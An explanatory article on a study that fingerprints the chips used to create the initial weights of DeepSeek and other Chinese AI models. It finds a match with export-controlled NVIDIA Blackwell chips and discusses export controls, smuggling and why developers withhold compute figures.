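US officials have alleged that DeepSeek uses Blackwell chips but have published no technical evidence, according to Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. The study, published in November 2026, looked for evidence in the models themselves.

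Before training starts, a developer fills a model with random numbers, which software generates from a starting value called a seed. The numbers also depend on how the chip divides the work among its cores. Training changes them but leaves traces of the originals. Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for ones that reproduced those traces. DeepSeek's V4-Flash matched a Blackwell chip with 148 cores, NVIDIA's B200 or B300, and V4-Pro matched one with 152, the GB200 or GB300. V3 matched the Hopper generation, as expected if DeepSeek used H800s.

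The match looks solid. With that many combinations, chance alone would produce a best match of about 8 standard deviations, but the strongest evidence for each of the six models that matched Blackwell was at least 49 standard deviations. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware. For V4-Flash, Unemployment Labs confirmed the result on a physical Blackwell chip and ruled out the one alternative it had found, a specially configured AMD chip.

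The match is weaker evidence of which chip trained V4, because the fingerprint identifies the chip that created the initial weights, and a developer can create the weights on one machine and train them on another. The 24 correct answers suggest that developers rarely switch. But DeepSeek was reportedly moving its software between NVIDIA and Ascend, so it is more likely than most to be an exception. The method also cannot distinguish the H800 from the H100, which the US has restricted since 2022, so it doesn't refute the sceptics who thought DeepSeek had trained V3 on better chips than it admitted.

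Unemployment Labs also estimated the number of chips, which DeepSeek did not disclose. It divided V4-Pro's FLOP by the speed of a Blackwell chip at 35% utilisation and assumed a run of two to three months, which gave 2,000 to 2,500 chips. That would be roughly 3 million to 5.5 million GPU-hours, fewer than the 7.9 million estimated earlier for H800s. The method gives only a rough idea of the cluster's size, with a wider range of 750 to 6,000 chips.

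A Blackwell fingerprint does not prove that anyone broke the law. Unemployment Labs could not tell where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them. Renting them abroad may have been legal before November 2026, although Morrison Foerster notes that the bureau's claims in its new rule about the status of earlier arrangements are contestable. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, described purchases by overseas subsidiaries as another possible route. The US government issued guidance in response. Lawyers in Liu (2026), *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, regard it as a clarification of existing rules more than a new restriction. If they are right, such purchases already needed a licence.

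Smuggling is also possible. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators on 3 December, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Huang maintained that NVIDIA had complied with the controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips have ended up in China. At 2 kilowatts per chip, that would be 750,000 chips, 300 times the upper end of the best estimate for V4-Pro. Part of the evidence is that China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping there, because China counts goods that pass through other countries. Those statistics include ordinary servers, and none of this evidence concerns DeepSeek specifically.

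The main claims about V4's hardware have different standing:

| Claim | Who makes it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| One component works on both NVIDIA and Ascend chips | DeepSeek | Developer's own statement |
| DeepSeek worked on moving its training software to Ascend | 36Kr | Press report from unnamed insiders |
| DeepSeek trained V4 on NVIDIA chips | ChinaTalk | Commentators' conclusion |
| DeepSeek uses Blackwell chips | US officials | Allegation without published technical evidence |
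| Blackwell chips created V4's initial weights | Unemployment Labs | Technical finding |
| Smugglers have taken computers with NVIDIA chips to China | Huang | Supplier's admission, not about DeepSeek |

The account that fits most of this evidence is that DeepSeek tried Ascend and then pre-trained V4 on Blackwell. DeepSeek has admitted neither.

### How much the controls explain

If DeepSeek did use Blackwell, it had the same reason to withhold GPU-hours for V4-Flash as for V4-Pro. Selective advertising and the EU threshold explain the omission much better for V4-Pro, the larger model. Moonshot AI's record looks similar. It named the H800 for Kimi K2 and K2.5, but Unemployment Labs lists no such disclosure for Kimi K3, which also matched Blackwell.

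Two other cases weaken the explanation. DeepSeek had already stopped publishing GPU-hours with V3.2, which it built on V3's weights. It may have used newer chips for the additional training, which a fingerprint from V3's initial weights could not reveal, but there is no evidence that it did. Alibaba has withheld details of its chips and GPU-hours since 2023, when DeepSeek faced the same controls and was about to start publishing such details. In the newest Qwen models that Unemployment Labs could read, the fingerprints match Hopper chips. Alibaba might still have H100s to hide, but it was withholding these details before the Blackwell generation, and the controls don't explain why the two companies behaved so differently.

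### The US outbound investment rule

A US Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 gives Chinese developers a possible reason to withhold FLOP totals. It restricts American investment in Chinese companies that develop AI. Investors must notify the Treasury of many deals if the company's model takes more than 10^23 operations to train, and the rule bans those deals above 10^25. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the ban applies above 10^24. The rule exempts most purchases of publicly traded shares.

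By the first formula, V3 and both V4 models fall between the two main limits, with V4-Pro just below the upper one. The timing is suggestive, because 36Kr reported that DeepSeek opened to outside investment in mid-April 2026, about a week before it released V4. A published total above 10^25 could have ruled out American investors then.

The investment rule is a weaker explanation than the chip controls because it concerns total training compute, which investors could already estimate from what these developers disclosed. DeepSeek disclosed parameter and token counts, so GPU-hours would have added little, as with the EU threshold. ChinaTalk's translation also does not identify any prospective investor as American. Z.ai likewise disclosed enough to estimate GLM-5.3-Flash's compute, and the rule matters less to Z.ai because it is a listed company and traded shares are exempt.

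### Pride in Chinese chips

Some Chinese developers, however, have an incentive to disclose their hardware. In January 2026, Z.ai announced that it had trained GLM-Image, an open image model, entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The US had put Z.ai on the Entity List a year earlier, so the company had less to lose by naming Huawei and could present the model as proof that it did not need American hardware. Z.ai's claim does not cover its language models, and the newest of those that Unemployment Labs could read match NVIDIA's Hopper generation.

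The food delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", meaning large clusters of chips designed for AI. Unemployment Labs found no NVIDIA fingerprint in the weights, which is consistent with this claim. Meituan advertised its independence from GPUs but did not say who made the chips it used instead.

DeepSeek readily names Huawei when it has results to show, such as its code for running V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips. Pre-training V4 on Ascend would have been a much greater achievement and would have pleased Beijing, so the lack of an announcement is further evidence that it did not happen. However, the US warning about Ascend gives DeepSeek some reason to keep quiet even if it did.

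### American and European developers

American and European developers can legally buy NVIDIA's best chips, so they take little risk in naming them. Meta and OpenAI named H100s, Mistral named H200s, and Google named its own TPUs. NVIDIA states that it used the GB200, a kind of chip that a Chinese developer might need to hide, for part of Nemotron-3 Ultra's training. Google and Mistral don't disclose how long their training runs lasted, but that omission has no obvious connection with export controls.

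The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. That threshold might have given open model developers a reason not to publish FLOP totals, but the rule exempted weights that anyone could download. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

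Keeping information from Chinese competitors would be a strange reason for American developers to withhold a compute total while publishing the weights. Mistral named NVIDIA's chips when it announced Mistral Large 3, even though it might prefer not to advertise its dependence on American chips, since many European governments want alternatives to US technology.
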